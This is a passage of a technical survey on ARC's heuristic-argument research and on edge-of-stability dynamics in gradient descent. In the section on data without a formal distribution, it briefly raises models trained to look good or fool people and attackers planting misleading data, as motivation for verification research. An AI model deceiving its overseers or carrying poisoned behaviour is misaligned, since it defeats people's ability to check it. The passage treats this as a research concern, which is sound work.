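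None of these results is yet a theorem. Nguyen and Barbier assume that each student feature overlaps little with the wrong teacher features and that its overlap with the right one settles to a definite value. They can prove the first assumption only when all the output weights are equal. Barbier and colleagues assume that the outputs of the teacher and of sampled students on a new input are jointly Gaussian. They tested this directly and found an average discrepancy of 1.5 percent in one summary of the distribution. They believe their formulas are exact for some nonlinear functions φ but are unsure about others, including ReLU.

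For φ(z) = z² and Gaussian weights, the theory can be compared with a theorem, which implies that the student never recovers the teacher's individual units. When Barbier and colleagues solved their equations for hidden layers narrower than the input, the student seemed to recover them. The predicted average of ln Z was still within about 1 percent of the correct value, so the disagreement may come from numerical error in solving the equations. It could also come from a flaw in the theory, and simulations of networks with 200 inputs could easily miss an error of that size.

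## The case for formalized heuristic arguments

Many of the calculations in the previous section rely on unproved assumptions, for example that certain outputs are jointly Gaussian. Physicists choose such assumptions by judgment and test them by experiment. They have no general rules for when an assumption is reasonable, or for how to correct the answer if the assumption fails. ARC wants to state such rules precisely enough for a computer to follow.

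ARC's main reason for formalizing heuristic arguments is that worst-case error bounds are loose, which weakened the compact proofs in an earlier section. In an example from slides from the Topos Institute (2024), the largest difference within a row of one product of weight matrices is about 1.8, but a bound that handles the matrices one at a time gives about 97. ARC would instead presume that the errors are unrelated, estimate their combined effect, and revise the estimate if someone points out a connection between them.

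### The presumption of independence

Suppose we have estimates of two quantities X and Y but know nothing about how they are related. Christiano and colleagues would then estimate the average of their product as

E[XY] ≈ E[X] E[Y]

They call this the presumption of independence. The mathematician Terence Tao had described the same rule in 2012, and it is useful well beyond prime numbers. SHA-256, for example, is a standard function that scrambles data into a string of 256 bits. Is there a 256-bit input for which every output bit is zero? If the output bits are unbiased and independent, each input gives all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so if their outputs are also unrelated, the chance that at least one works is

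1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63 percent

The answer is either yes or no. The 63 percent is a best guess for someone who can't check every input, and it doesn't account for the possibility that a cryptographer will find a pattern in the function.

Christiano and colleagues looked at a random sample from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and guessed that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75 percent of the list. They cautioned against taking the figure too seriously, because without formal rules nobody can measure how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions.

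### Heuristic estimators

A proof verifier is a program that checks a purported proof of a given statement. A heuristic estimator would be a similar program for arguments that fall short of proof. It would take an expression Y and a set of arguments π₁, …, π_m, and return a best guess at the value of Y, written G(Y | π₁, …, π_m). Neither program has to find the arguments itself.

| | Proof verifier | Heuristic estimator |
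|---|---|---|
| Input | a statement and a purported proof | an expression and any number of arguments |
| Output | true, false or no verdict | a number |
| With no arguments | no verdict | a default estimate |
| After one valid argument | the question is settled | the estimate may still change |

In an example from ARC, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before anyone calculates a root, the best guess is 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. The sixth digit of √101 = 10.049875… is 5, so adding this calculation to the argument raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The sixth digit of √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

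The argument about √101 was correct but moved the estimate further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues think that no estimator can avoid this, and that anyone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some. They want an estimator with six other properties:

- the estimate of a constant is that constant;
- the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y;
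- for any proof that X ≥ 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator has seen;
- irrelevant arguments change nothing;
- repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing;
- if no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

Simple candidates for a heuristic estimator fail, such as taking the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds. Suppose that A and B are each 0 or 1 and that nobody can prove anything more about them. Then AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) each get an estimate of ½. These estimates add up to 2, but the products themselves must add up to 1, because exactly one of them is 1 and the rest are 0.

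Another candidate treats the inputs to every gate of a logic circuit as independent. For (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) with random inputs, it estimates the probability that the output is true as ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because both halves use x₂. Christiano and colleagues designed an estimator that takes as input advice about which correlations to track, but it often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

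### Predictable errors

Even an estimator with all six properties might behave unreasonably, so ARC looked for further requirements. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it had reason to think that the digit of √102 would lower its estimate, it should lower the estimate already. Probability theory has a law of this kind, the law of iterated expectations, and a direct translation is

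G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

where Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a part of it. In the example, an estimator that knows only the digit of √101 should expect its estimate after the next digit to be 90.5, the same as now.

ARC found two problems with this equation. A program could satisfy it by recognizing expressions of this form and returning the required answer, without otherwise becoming more sensible. The equation also gives little guidance on simple expressions, because it concerns the program's estimates of its own output.

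The researchers then replaced the outer G with an ordinary average over some distribution of expressions. They required that

E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) X] = 0

for each quantity X that the arguments supply as a clue to Y. If the error were correlated with X, adding a multiple of X would improve the estimate. Linear regression produces estimates with this property, but the regression can be impossible to carry out in practice. One test was to estimate the average product of n jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero, which is a sum over all ways of pairing the variables. For four variables it is

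C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃

where C_ij is the covariance of variables i and j. For 20 variables there are more than 650 million terms. Two arguments may each supply a part of the sum that is easy to calculate, but ARC proved that finding the regression weights to combine such parts is NP-hard, which means that no fast method is likely to exist.

A second test used the permanent of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but with a plus sign on every term. The permanent of a matrix with no negative entries cannot be negative, but regression could still give a negative estimate for it. ARC knew a natural way to combine the same arguments that avoided this problem, but that method did not meet the requirement. The researchers therefore abandoned the requirement and left open how to formalize the idea of unpredictable errors.

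### Surprise accounting

ARC also needed a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. ARC measures them in bits of surprise, where an event of probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the fact given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts how many times something in it just happened to work out. For example, noticing that a gate is an OR when it could equally have been an AND adds one bit of surprise.

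ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise of the outputs | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 × log₂(1/0.5) = 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 | 107.25 |
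| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) = 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which accounts for most of the improvement from 256 bits to 107. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves of the circuit slightly anticorrelated. This pattern takes 15 bits to describe and saves just over 15, so on its own it barely reduces the total. Combined with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, so one of the two must always be TRUE. ARC built the circuit by generating a random top half and negating it, so there should be no further structure to find.

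In this case the best explanation is also a proof. For a cryptographic hash function, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the output as random. By the same criterion, a lookup table can explain a network that has memorized facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

### An estimate for a trained transformer

Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied these ideas to a network like those Gross and colleagues studied with compact proofs. The network takes ten different whole numbers from 1 to 64 and should output the largest. Wu estimated its "soft accuracy", the average probability it assigns to the correct answer.

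The calculation runs separately for each possible largest number. It derives the distribution of the attention scores from the model's weights, then the distributions of the attention weights, the output scores and the final probability. It represents each distribution by ten numbers, which are the averages of ten equally likely ranges. Where it needs a joint distribution that would be hard to find, it assumes independence.

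The estimate took about three seconds and came to 0.99992, compared with a measured value of 0.99990. The cubic proofs of Gross and colleagues guaranteed 95.3 percent on average for networks that take four numbers, but the figures are not directly comparable because those proofs used ordinary accuracy and allowed repeated numbers.

Producing an estimate close to 1 for a nearly perfect network is an easy test, so Wu also added random noise to every parameter and repeated the calculation for 100 noisy versions. The estimates were too high by about 2.5 percentage points on average. Using more than ten ranges consistently lowered the estimates, so the coarse distributions may account for part of the error. Wu also suspected that the argument contains more surprise than ARC's accounting allows for a network of this size, which would make it a poor explanation even though its estimate is accurate.

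### What "mechanistic" means

ARC now calls such estimates "mechanistic", though it has no formal definition of the word. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), an ARC researcher writing in a personal capacity gives the working rule that one should never assume unchecked behavior looks like the behavior already checked. The rule also applies to a network's parts, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator may not treat them as correlated in general on that basis.

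The researcher's example uses the Liouville function λ(i), which is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors and λ(12) = −1. The aim is to estimate the average of λ over the first 2³⁰ whole numbers, about a billion. Suppose we check 1,000 of them and find 520 values of +1 and 480 of −1, which add up to 40.

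- A sampling estimate divides by the number of values checked, which gives 40/1,000 = 0.04.
- A mechanistic estimate presumes that the unchecked values are equally likely to be +1 or −1 and have nothing to do with the checked ones. They contribute zero, so it divides by the total count, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

If λ behaves like a series of coin flips, the true average is typically about 1/√(2³⁰), or 0.00003, in size. The mechanistic estimate is off by about that much, while the sampling estimate is typically off by about 0.03. But if λ were nearly always +1, the mechanistic estimate would be badly wrong until someone supplied an argument explaining why. The 1,000 numbers can be chosen at random, as long as the estimator doesn't treat them as representative.

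Mathematicians can prove that the average of λ tends to zero. The researcher wrote that the independence of its values was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers (discussed in a later section). The hypothesis implies only that the sum of λ up to N grows hardly faster than √N, as it would if the values were coin flips. That would be enough to support the estimate above, but not to prove that the values are fully independent.

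### The matching sampling principle

For years ARC had no benchmark for its estimates. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) adopts random sampling as the standard to match. Let M be a type of network, θ its parameters, x a random input and c a second random input called the context. The matching sampling principle holds that every M has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

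1. G takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. On average over contexts, its squared error is no larger than that of sampling 1/ε² inputs:

   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)]

3. G is mechanistic.

The context prevents π from simply containing the network's average output, because π is too short to list the answers for every context. The third condition is informal, so the principle is not yet precise enough to prove or refute.

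Suppose that a circuit has 100 input bits but only the first ten affect its output, and that by chance it gives TRUE for 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49 percent from 50. An estimator with an explanation that identifies the ten relevant bits can run all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. If it has time for only 512, it can count the rest as half TRUE, with a typical error of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 for sampling 512 inputs. ARC asks only that estimators match sampling in general, because no explanation can replace running a network when its remaining behavior is effectively random. ARC expects larger gains for trained networks, which have more structure.

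ARC has solved a problem closely related to the perceptron. Given k random planes through the origin, the task is to estimate what fraction of directions lies on the correct side of all of them. This fraction is the volume Z from the previous section for one particular dataset, whereas the replica method describes typical datasets. ARC's algorithm adds one plane at a time and uses a polynomial to approximate the region on the correct side of the planes added so far. ARC has also developed a method for networks with random weights, tested in a later section. Both cases show that mechanistic estimates can compete with sampling. But the explanation π is empty in both because there is no learned structure to describe, so they don't test whether explanations of trained networks exist.

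### Whether explanations exist and can be found

ARC bases its belief that every network has an explanation on the no-coincidence principle. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* states this principle as the claim that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it to the estimator G. For example, a random reversible circuit on N bits should behave like a random shuffle of the 2^N possible strings. The chance that it leaves every string unchanged would then be 1/(2^N)!, which is one in 40,320 for three bits and less than one in 10²⁶³⁹ for ten. If someone finds a ten-bit circuit that does this, it is reasonable to look for a cause, such as the second half of the circuit undoing the first.

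Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that people have eventually explained essentially every surprising result of this kind in mathematics and physics. Critics have looked for exceptions. One possible exception is the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of 4 there is a square matrix of that size with entries of ±1 and perpendicular rows. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers had failed to find a simple reason. The principle is hard to test with such cases, because there may always be a reason that nobody has found yet.

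Christiano considers it very likely that explanations exist, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable at "less than 50-50". The hope is that explaining a behavior is not much harder than producing it, so that gradient descent could find both the network and its explanation. But most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs to anyone with realistic computing power. Trained weights might hide their structure equally well. ARC therefore wants to build the explanation during training, recording each structure as it forms. If this took as long as the training itself, it would double the cost of training. Critics add that developers often start from a model they trained earlier, and might instead have to train a new one from scratch.

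ARC recommends a series of posts on such obstacles by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. Some critics doubt that one formal language can cover both logical proof and statistical reasoning. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* objects that ARC bases its plans on heuristic arguments without results that justify the choice. The matching sampling principle partly answers this criticism, because it replaces the search for a universal language with problems that ARC can visibly solve or fail to solve.

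So far, problems involving learned structure have been hard. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Even at this size, there are models that nobody can fully explain. According to the June 2026 essay, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into a better estimate, and continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

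### Data without a formal distribution

Liouville's function and the max-of-k task have exact definitions, but nobody can write down the distribution of prompts that people send to a language model. A model's weights alone also can't explain everything it does. For example, it follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text did. Critics worry about which facts ARC would let an explanation treat as brute facts. If the link between "Barack" and "Obama" is allowed, "the model behaves well when asked to" could be allowed too, and that is the kind of claim ARC wants to check.

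ARC's researchers used to think they would have to leave some facts about a network's own computations unexplained. They now aim to explain all of them and to accept brute facts only about the data. The June 2026 essay defends this on the grounds that training has heavily optimized a model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimized the outside world in this way. ARC would therefore learn about the data from samples but analyze the model mechanistically. ARC's researchers answer the worry about good behavior by arguing that "the model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts about the data would not adopt it.

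In the simplest case, the inputs come from a Gaussian with known variance and unknown mean, and T samples are available. The estimator uses the samples to infer the mean and then calculates the average output from the model's formula. If the model computes x², for instance, and the true mean and variance are both 1, the estimator's squared error is about 4/T, compared with 6/T for averaging the model's outputs on the same samples.

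The gain depends on knowing that the inputs are Gaussian, and there is no comparable formula for text. The model and the data are also harder to separate than the example suggests. An attacker can plant misleading examples in the data, as the essay acknowledges, and a model that searches the web or runs code depends on systems outside its weights. ARC has spent very little time on these problems so far because its researchers first want to explain networks whose inputs they can define exactly.

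## The edge of stability: when a theorem's assumption fails in practice

Theorems about training, such as the convergence theorems for very wide networks, often assume that the learning rate is small enough. Ordinary training breaks this assumption and usually succeeds anyway. Theorists disagree about how much a guarantee is worth when its assumption fails. Since 2021 researchers have measured how this assumption fails, explained the failure by heuristic calculation, and proved parts of the explanation.

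### The descent lemma

The sharpness S(θ) is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the loss's matrix of second derivatives. It measures how strongly the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. The descent lemma, a standard result of optimization theory, states that if the sharpness is at most ℓ everywhere, one step of gradient descent satisfies

ℒ(θ_(t+1)) ≤ ℒ(θ_t) − η(1 − ηℓ/2) ‖∇ℒ(θ_t)‖²

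If η is less than 2/ℓ, the factor in parentheses is positive, so the loss falls at every step until the gradient is zero. For a fixed learning rate, the proof therefore requires the sharpness to stay below 2/η, but only near the path that training takes.

A quadratic loss in one dimension, ½Sx², shows where the threshold comes from. Its gradient is Sx, so one step gives

x_(t+1) = x_t − ηS x_t = (1 − ηS) x_t

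The error shrinks if 1 − ηS is between −1 and 1, which for positive S means S < 2/η. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. If the sharpness is 190, each step multiplies the error by −0.9, and after 50 steps about half a percent of it remains. If the sharpness is 210, each step multiplies the error by −1.1, and after 50 steps it is about 117 times its original size. In both cases the factor is negative, so every step jumps over the minimum to the other side.

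For a quadratic loss with many parameters, the error along each eigenvector of the Hessian follows its own one-dimensional equation, so gradient descent diverges if the curvature along even one eigenvector exceeds 200.

### Sharpness in real training runs

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness while training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at every step. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units, trained to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The sharpness rose almost continually, a trend they called progressive sharpening. With η = 0.01, it reached 200, and the parameters began to jump back and forth along the top eigenvector, a little further each time, as they would on a quadratic. About 215 steps later, the jumps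 were large enough to make the loss spike.

On a quadratic, the loss would then grow without limit. Here, the sharpness stopped rising and stayed at or just above 200, and the loss went up and down from step to step but continued to fall over longer periods. This regime is called the edge of stability. Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues had conjectured much of this behavior in 2020 from experiments with small batches.

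Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found the same pattern in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, each trained with two losses. They also found it in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text, in deep linear networks, and in standard VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. When they lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near the new threshold. With cross-entropy loss, however, the sharpness usually dropped at the end of training, and wider networks sharpened less.

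A smaller learning rate can restore the lemma's guarantee, but training then takes much longer. In one VGG network, the sharpness would rise from 6.3 to about 2,228 if the learning rate were small enough to keep it below the threshold throughout training. That learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, for which the threshold is only 12.5, training took 329 steps. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues also tried resetting the learning rate at each step to 1 divided by the current sharpness, the value for which the lemma guarantees the largest decrease in the loss. A constant learning rate performed much better, even though it often increased the loss.

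None of this contradicts the descent lemma, which doesn't cover steps taken where the sharpness is above 2/η. The mistake was assuming that training satisfies the lemma's condition. Informal reasoning did no better, because the usual quadratic approximation of the loss predicts divergence in that regime.

### Self-stabilization

The quadratic approximation leaves out the third derivatives of the loss. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that these are what prevents divergence. Suppose that the parameters are a distance x from a reference point θ̄, in the direction of the top eigenvector u. The gradient there is

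∇ℒ(θ̄ + xu) = ∇ℒ(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S + …

The term xSu causes the jumping. The next term, ½x²∇S, points in the direction in which the sharpness increases fastest. Gradient descent subtracts η times the whole expression, so each step also moves the parameters by −½ηx²∇S, which lowers the sharpness. Because x is squared, this effect is the same on both sides of the valley and is strong only when the jumps are large.

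Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Let α = −∇ℒ·∇S, which measures how fast ordinary training raises the sharpness, and let β = ‖∇S‖². Ignoring smaller terms, Damian and colleagues obtain

x_(t+1) = −(1 + ηy_t) x_t

y_(t+1) = y_t + η(α − βx_t²/2)

With η = 0.01 and y = 10, the first equation gives the factor of −1.1 again. The two equations together produce a cycle:

1. While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηα per step.
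2. Once it passes 2/η, the jumps grow exponentially.
3. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall.
4. Once the sharpness is below 2/η, the jumps shrink, and the cycle begins again.

After a change of variables, these are approximately the equations that ecologists use for populations of predators and prey.

After this heuristic derivation, Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent stays close to the path of a procedure that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The theorem assumes that only one eigenvalue has reached the threshold, that progressive sharpening occurs, and that the higher derivatives of the loss are well behaved. They checked several of these conditions numerically. The predicted loss and sharpness closely matched training runs of a small fully connected network, a convolutional network and a two-layer transformer. In some other experiments,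 especially with logistic loss, the condition on the fourth derivative failed, and they had to use more general equations.

The theorem covers only a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√α). In a vision transformer trained with η = 0.01, the sharpness took about 2,900 steps to reach 200. That is an average rise of at most 0.07 per step, so α is roughly 7 and 1/(η√α) is about 38. In the simplified equations, a small cycle lasts about 4.4 times as long, or some 170 steps. The theorem therefore covers a period comparable to one cycle, up to an unspecified constant, while training lasts for thousands of steps. Damian and colleagues left open whether the argument could be repeated to cover a longer period. They also left open the case of several eigenvalues at the threshold, which is common later in training and makes the motion much more erratic.

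### Central flow

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided the details of the jumps by averaging over them. The average of x is zero, so the term xSu disappears. The average of x² is some positive number σ², so the sharpness-reducing term remains. In continuous time, the smoothed path follows

dθ/dt = −η [∇ℒ(θ) + ½σ²∇S(θ)]

This is the central flow for one eigenvalue at the threshold. To find σ², they required the sharpness to stay at 2/η, as it does in experiments. Under this equation the sharpness changes at the rate η(α − ½σ²β), which is zero only if

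σ² = 2α/β

This removes the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness. While the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation is ordinary gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. If several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ². Σ is the only covariance matrix that confines the oscillations to the span of the corresponding eigenvectors and keeps every eigenvalue from rising above 2/η.

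The central flow also predicts the average loss along the real, oscillating path:

average loss = ℒ(θ(t)) + tr(Σ)/η

Here θ(t) is the smoothed path and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the oscillations. Cohen, Damian and colleagues proved that the first term never increases. The result is weaker than the descent lemma's conclusion because it applies to the solution of a differential equation, and they did not prove that real training stays close to that solution.

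They tested this by running the optimizer and the flow from the same starting weights on six architectures: a convolutional network, a ResNet, a vision transformer, an LSTM, a sequence transformer and Mamba, a more recent sequence model. The image models learned part of CIFAR-10 and the sequence models learned to sort. In general, the optimizer's path stayed close to the flow, and much closer than to gradient flow. In one stretch of the vision transformer's training, when three eigenvalues were at the threshold, the flow correctly predicted the average size of the oscillations along each of the three directions. Agreement on the sharpness is weaker evidence, because they had assumed its value of 2/η when deriving the flow.

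Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived a similar flow for RMSProp, an optimizer that adjusts the step size of each parameter separately. According to this flow, RMSProp moves toward regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps. When they removed this effect from the equation, the loss fell more slowly. The flow therefore helps explain why RMSProp is fast, in addition to fitting its loss curves.

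The central flow has several limits, which its authors list:

- Simulating it is expensive, so they used only small networks and datasets. They expect it to work for larger ones because the edge of stability looks similar there.
- Its accuracy declines as the learning rate increases. At very large learning rates real training sometimes diverges, which the flow never does.
- It is often less accurate for cross-entropy than for squared error. They have no satisfactory explanation for this.
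- It can fail for networks with non-smooth parts. When they gradually changed a network's activation function from the smooth GELU to ReLU, which has a corner at zero, the flow's accuracy got worse.

The limit on cross-entropy matters most for language models, which developers normally train with that loss.

### Proofs for special losses

Mathematicians have proved more about the edge of stability for particular loss functions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function on which gradient descent behaves as it does on neural networks. They rigorously analyzed a large region of it and explained why training ends with sharpness just below 2/η. Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, proved that the steps can follow a deterministic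 flow along the set of points with minimum loss, but their analysis applies only near that set. Other theorems cover logistic regression, simple two-layer networks, diagonal linear networks and losses that don't change when all the weights are rescaled. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, points out that these conclusions depend on the structure of each loss and don't readily carry over to others.

### Central flow as a formal limit

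A general theorem could describe a limit in which the central flow becomes exact. The obvious choice, letting the learning rate go to zero, doesn't work because the threshold 2/η then goes to infinity and training never reaches it. In September 2026, Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, proposed writing the loss as

f = g + εh

where g is a valley with steep walls and a level floor, h adds a gentle slope along the floor, and ε is small. Training then has three timescales. The parameters jump across the valley at every step, the self-stabilization cycles take on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the floor takes on the order of 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.0001, these are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps.

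Berthier treats the three times as independent variables and matches terms order by order. Whenever a correction that should stay small would grow without limit, he requires the cause of that growth to vanish. The leading term is the central flow, and the next one contains the self-stabilization cycles. The derivation is formal, and Berthier describes the results as "conjectures with strong supporting evidence".

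The calculation also extends Damian and colleagues' self-stabilization equations to several eigenvalues, which explains why the fluctuations don't die out once a second eigenvalue reaches the threshold. With one eigenvalue, an oscillation of constant size can balance progressive sharpening, and in neural networks the cycles settle into it. With two or more, generally no single pattern of jumps balances all the directions at once, so the pattern has to keep changing.

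Berthier had to assume that the averaged path never enters the region where the sharpness is above 2/η, and gives an example in which this is false. Take the loss

f = ½(y + x)x² − εy

where x is the position across the valley and y is the position along it. On the valley floor, the sharpness is y, which increases steadily during training. Nothing pushes x away from zero, so x is already exponentially small when y reaches 2/η. The jumps then take a long time to grow, while the sharpness continues to climb well past the threshold. By the time the jumps are large enough to lower it, the reaction is so violent that training diverges. Adding a slight slope across the valley, −εx, keeps x away from zero and makes the central flow accurate again.

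Berthier conjectures that the central flow always needs some disturbance of this kind, which could also be noise or rounding error. Real training has plenty of both, so the example gives little reason to distrust the central flow in practice. A theorem, however, would need a condition that excludes the example.

### Rod flow, edge flow and the edge coupling

Other researchers have replaced the central flow with equations that keep track of the cycles. In *Rod Flow*, Regis and Chewi (2026) treat two successive positions of the parameters as the ends of a rod. The rod's midpoint and length change smoothly, even though its ends swap sides at every step. They rewrite gradient descent exactly in terms of the midpoint and half-length, then approximate the result by differential equations.

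They proved that rod flow gives the correct threshold of 2/η on a quadratic, and solved it for the loss ½Sx² − ¼Qx⁴. When S is slightly above 2/η, the rod settles at a half-length whose square is

(S − 2/η)/Q

With η = 0.01, S = 210 and Q = 10, the half-length is 1, so x should jump between 1 and −1. Gradient descent does this, since the gradient at x = 1 is 210 − 10 = 200 and a step of 0.01 × 200 = 2 takes x to −1. Gradient descent diverged on the pure quadratic with the same sharpness of 210.

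Marion's edge flow, from June 2026, has separate equations for the center of the oscillation, its direction and its size. The equation for the size x is

dx/dt = (S − 2/η) x

Edge flow has an advantage over the central flow because its equations make the sharpness settle near 2/η, whereas the central flow imposes this as a constraint. Edge flow also takes less computation to simulate. At the coarsest setting it needs about three times as much as gradient descent, while the central flow requires repeated eigenvector calculations. Marion neglects some higher-order terms without bounding them, and the conditions under which the derivation holds are still unknown. According to Berthier, both rod flow and edge flow produce cycles, but often of the wrong size or at the wrong time, so they are only slightly more accurate than the central flow.

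Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, later derived both of the flows in its title from one expression. Elon Litman had introduced this expression, the edge coupling, earlier that year:

A(θ, θ′) = ℒ(θ) + ℒ(θ′) − ‖θ − θ′‖²/(2η)

Setting its derivative with respect to θ to zero gives θ′ = θ − η∇ℒ(θ), which is a gradient descent step from θ to θ′. Setting its derivative with respect to θ′ to zero gives a step from θ′ back to θ. Both derivatives are zero only if gradient descent stays at one point or alternates between two.

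Regis and Chewi obtain rod flow by letting the midpoint of θ and θ′ move downhill on the edge coupling while half their difference moves uphill. This also corrects an error that could make the original rod flow miss the start of the edge of stability. The central flow comes from a simpler approximation of the edge coupling, in which Σ enforces the limit on the sharpness.

| Model | What it describes | How it finds the size of the oscillations | What it averages over |
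|---|---|---|---|
| Central flow | smoothed path | by holding the sharpness at or below 2/η | jumps and cycles |
| Rod flow | midpoint and extent of successive positions | from a differential equation | jumps only |
| Edge flow | center, direction and size of the oscillation | from a differential equation | jumps only |

Regis and Chewi also used the edge coupling to derive rod flows and central flows for optimizers with momentum, including Adam and AdamW, which most language-model developers use. The threshold differs between optimizers. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) reports that it is 3.8/η with ordinary momentum of 0.9 and 38/η for Adam with the same momentum setting. Adam's threshold applies to a Hessian rescaled by the optimizer's step sizes for individual parameters. When Regis and Chewi trained a multilayer perceptron with AdamW, both flows matched the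 training run more closely than an equation without oscillations did.

### Training with minibatches

All these flows describe training without sampling noise, but practitioners nearly always use small random batches, or minibatches. The sharpness then doesn't settle at 2/η or at any other value that theorists can calculate from the training settings, though it tends to be lower when the learning rate is larger or the batches are smaller. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that, as in full-batch training, typical minibatch steps sometimes raise the expected loss and sometimes lower it, but smaller steps from the same points would consistently lower it.

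In 2024 Arseniy Andreyev and Pierfrancesco Beneventano reported that a different quantity settles near 2/η in minibatch training. It is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches. This suggests that theorists had been measuring the wrong kind of sharpness for minibatches, but it doesn't provide an equation for the path of training. Cohen, Damian and colleagues are unsure whether minibatch training oscillates around any deterministic path. They suggest looking for an equation that predicts only the loss or the network's outputs. They also argue that full-batch theory may be enough for designing optimizers, because the advantage of adaptive methods over plain gradient descent increases with batch size.

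### Credit on each side, and a missing theorem

Theorists who favor proof can fairly claim that the threshold of 2/η came from rigorous analysis. Experimenters knew from it which quantity to measure and at what value to expect a change. The theorem of Damian and colleagues also has conditions that a researcher can check during training, whereas nobody has worked out in advance when the central flow will be accurate.

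Theorists who accept unproved approximations can claim the better description of training. The central flow covers several unstable directions and follows runs for thousands of steps, which no theorem for general networks does. These theorists could also use it before anyone had even a formal derivation. But they didn't predict the edge of stability, because experiments revealed it first. The episode resembles the revision of a heuristic argument. The quadratic estimate was reasonable until measurements showed that something was missing, and adding the third-order term repaired it.

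Neither the theorem nor the flows explain progressive sharpening, the tendency of a neural network's loss to sharpen along the training path. The theorem assumes it, and the flows take the loss as given.

To settle the matter, a theorem would have to apply to networks, data and learning rates that people use. It would show that, for nearly all random starting weights, gradient descent stays within a stated distance of the central flow for a whole training run. It would allow several eigenvalues at the threshold and derive progressive sharpening from the network and the data. This distance would also have to be small enough to be useful, which is hard to prove even before training reaches the edge. The known bounds on the distance between gradient descent and gradient flow grow exponentially with time, although in experiments the two paths stay close while the sharpness is below 2/η. For minibatch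 training, theorists would first have to find an equation that corresponds to the central flow.

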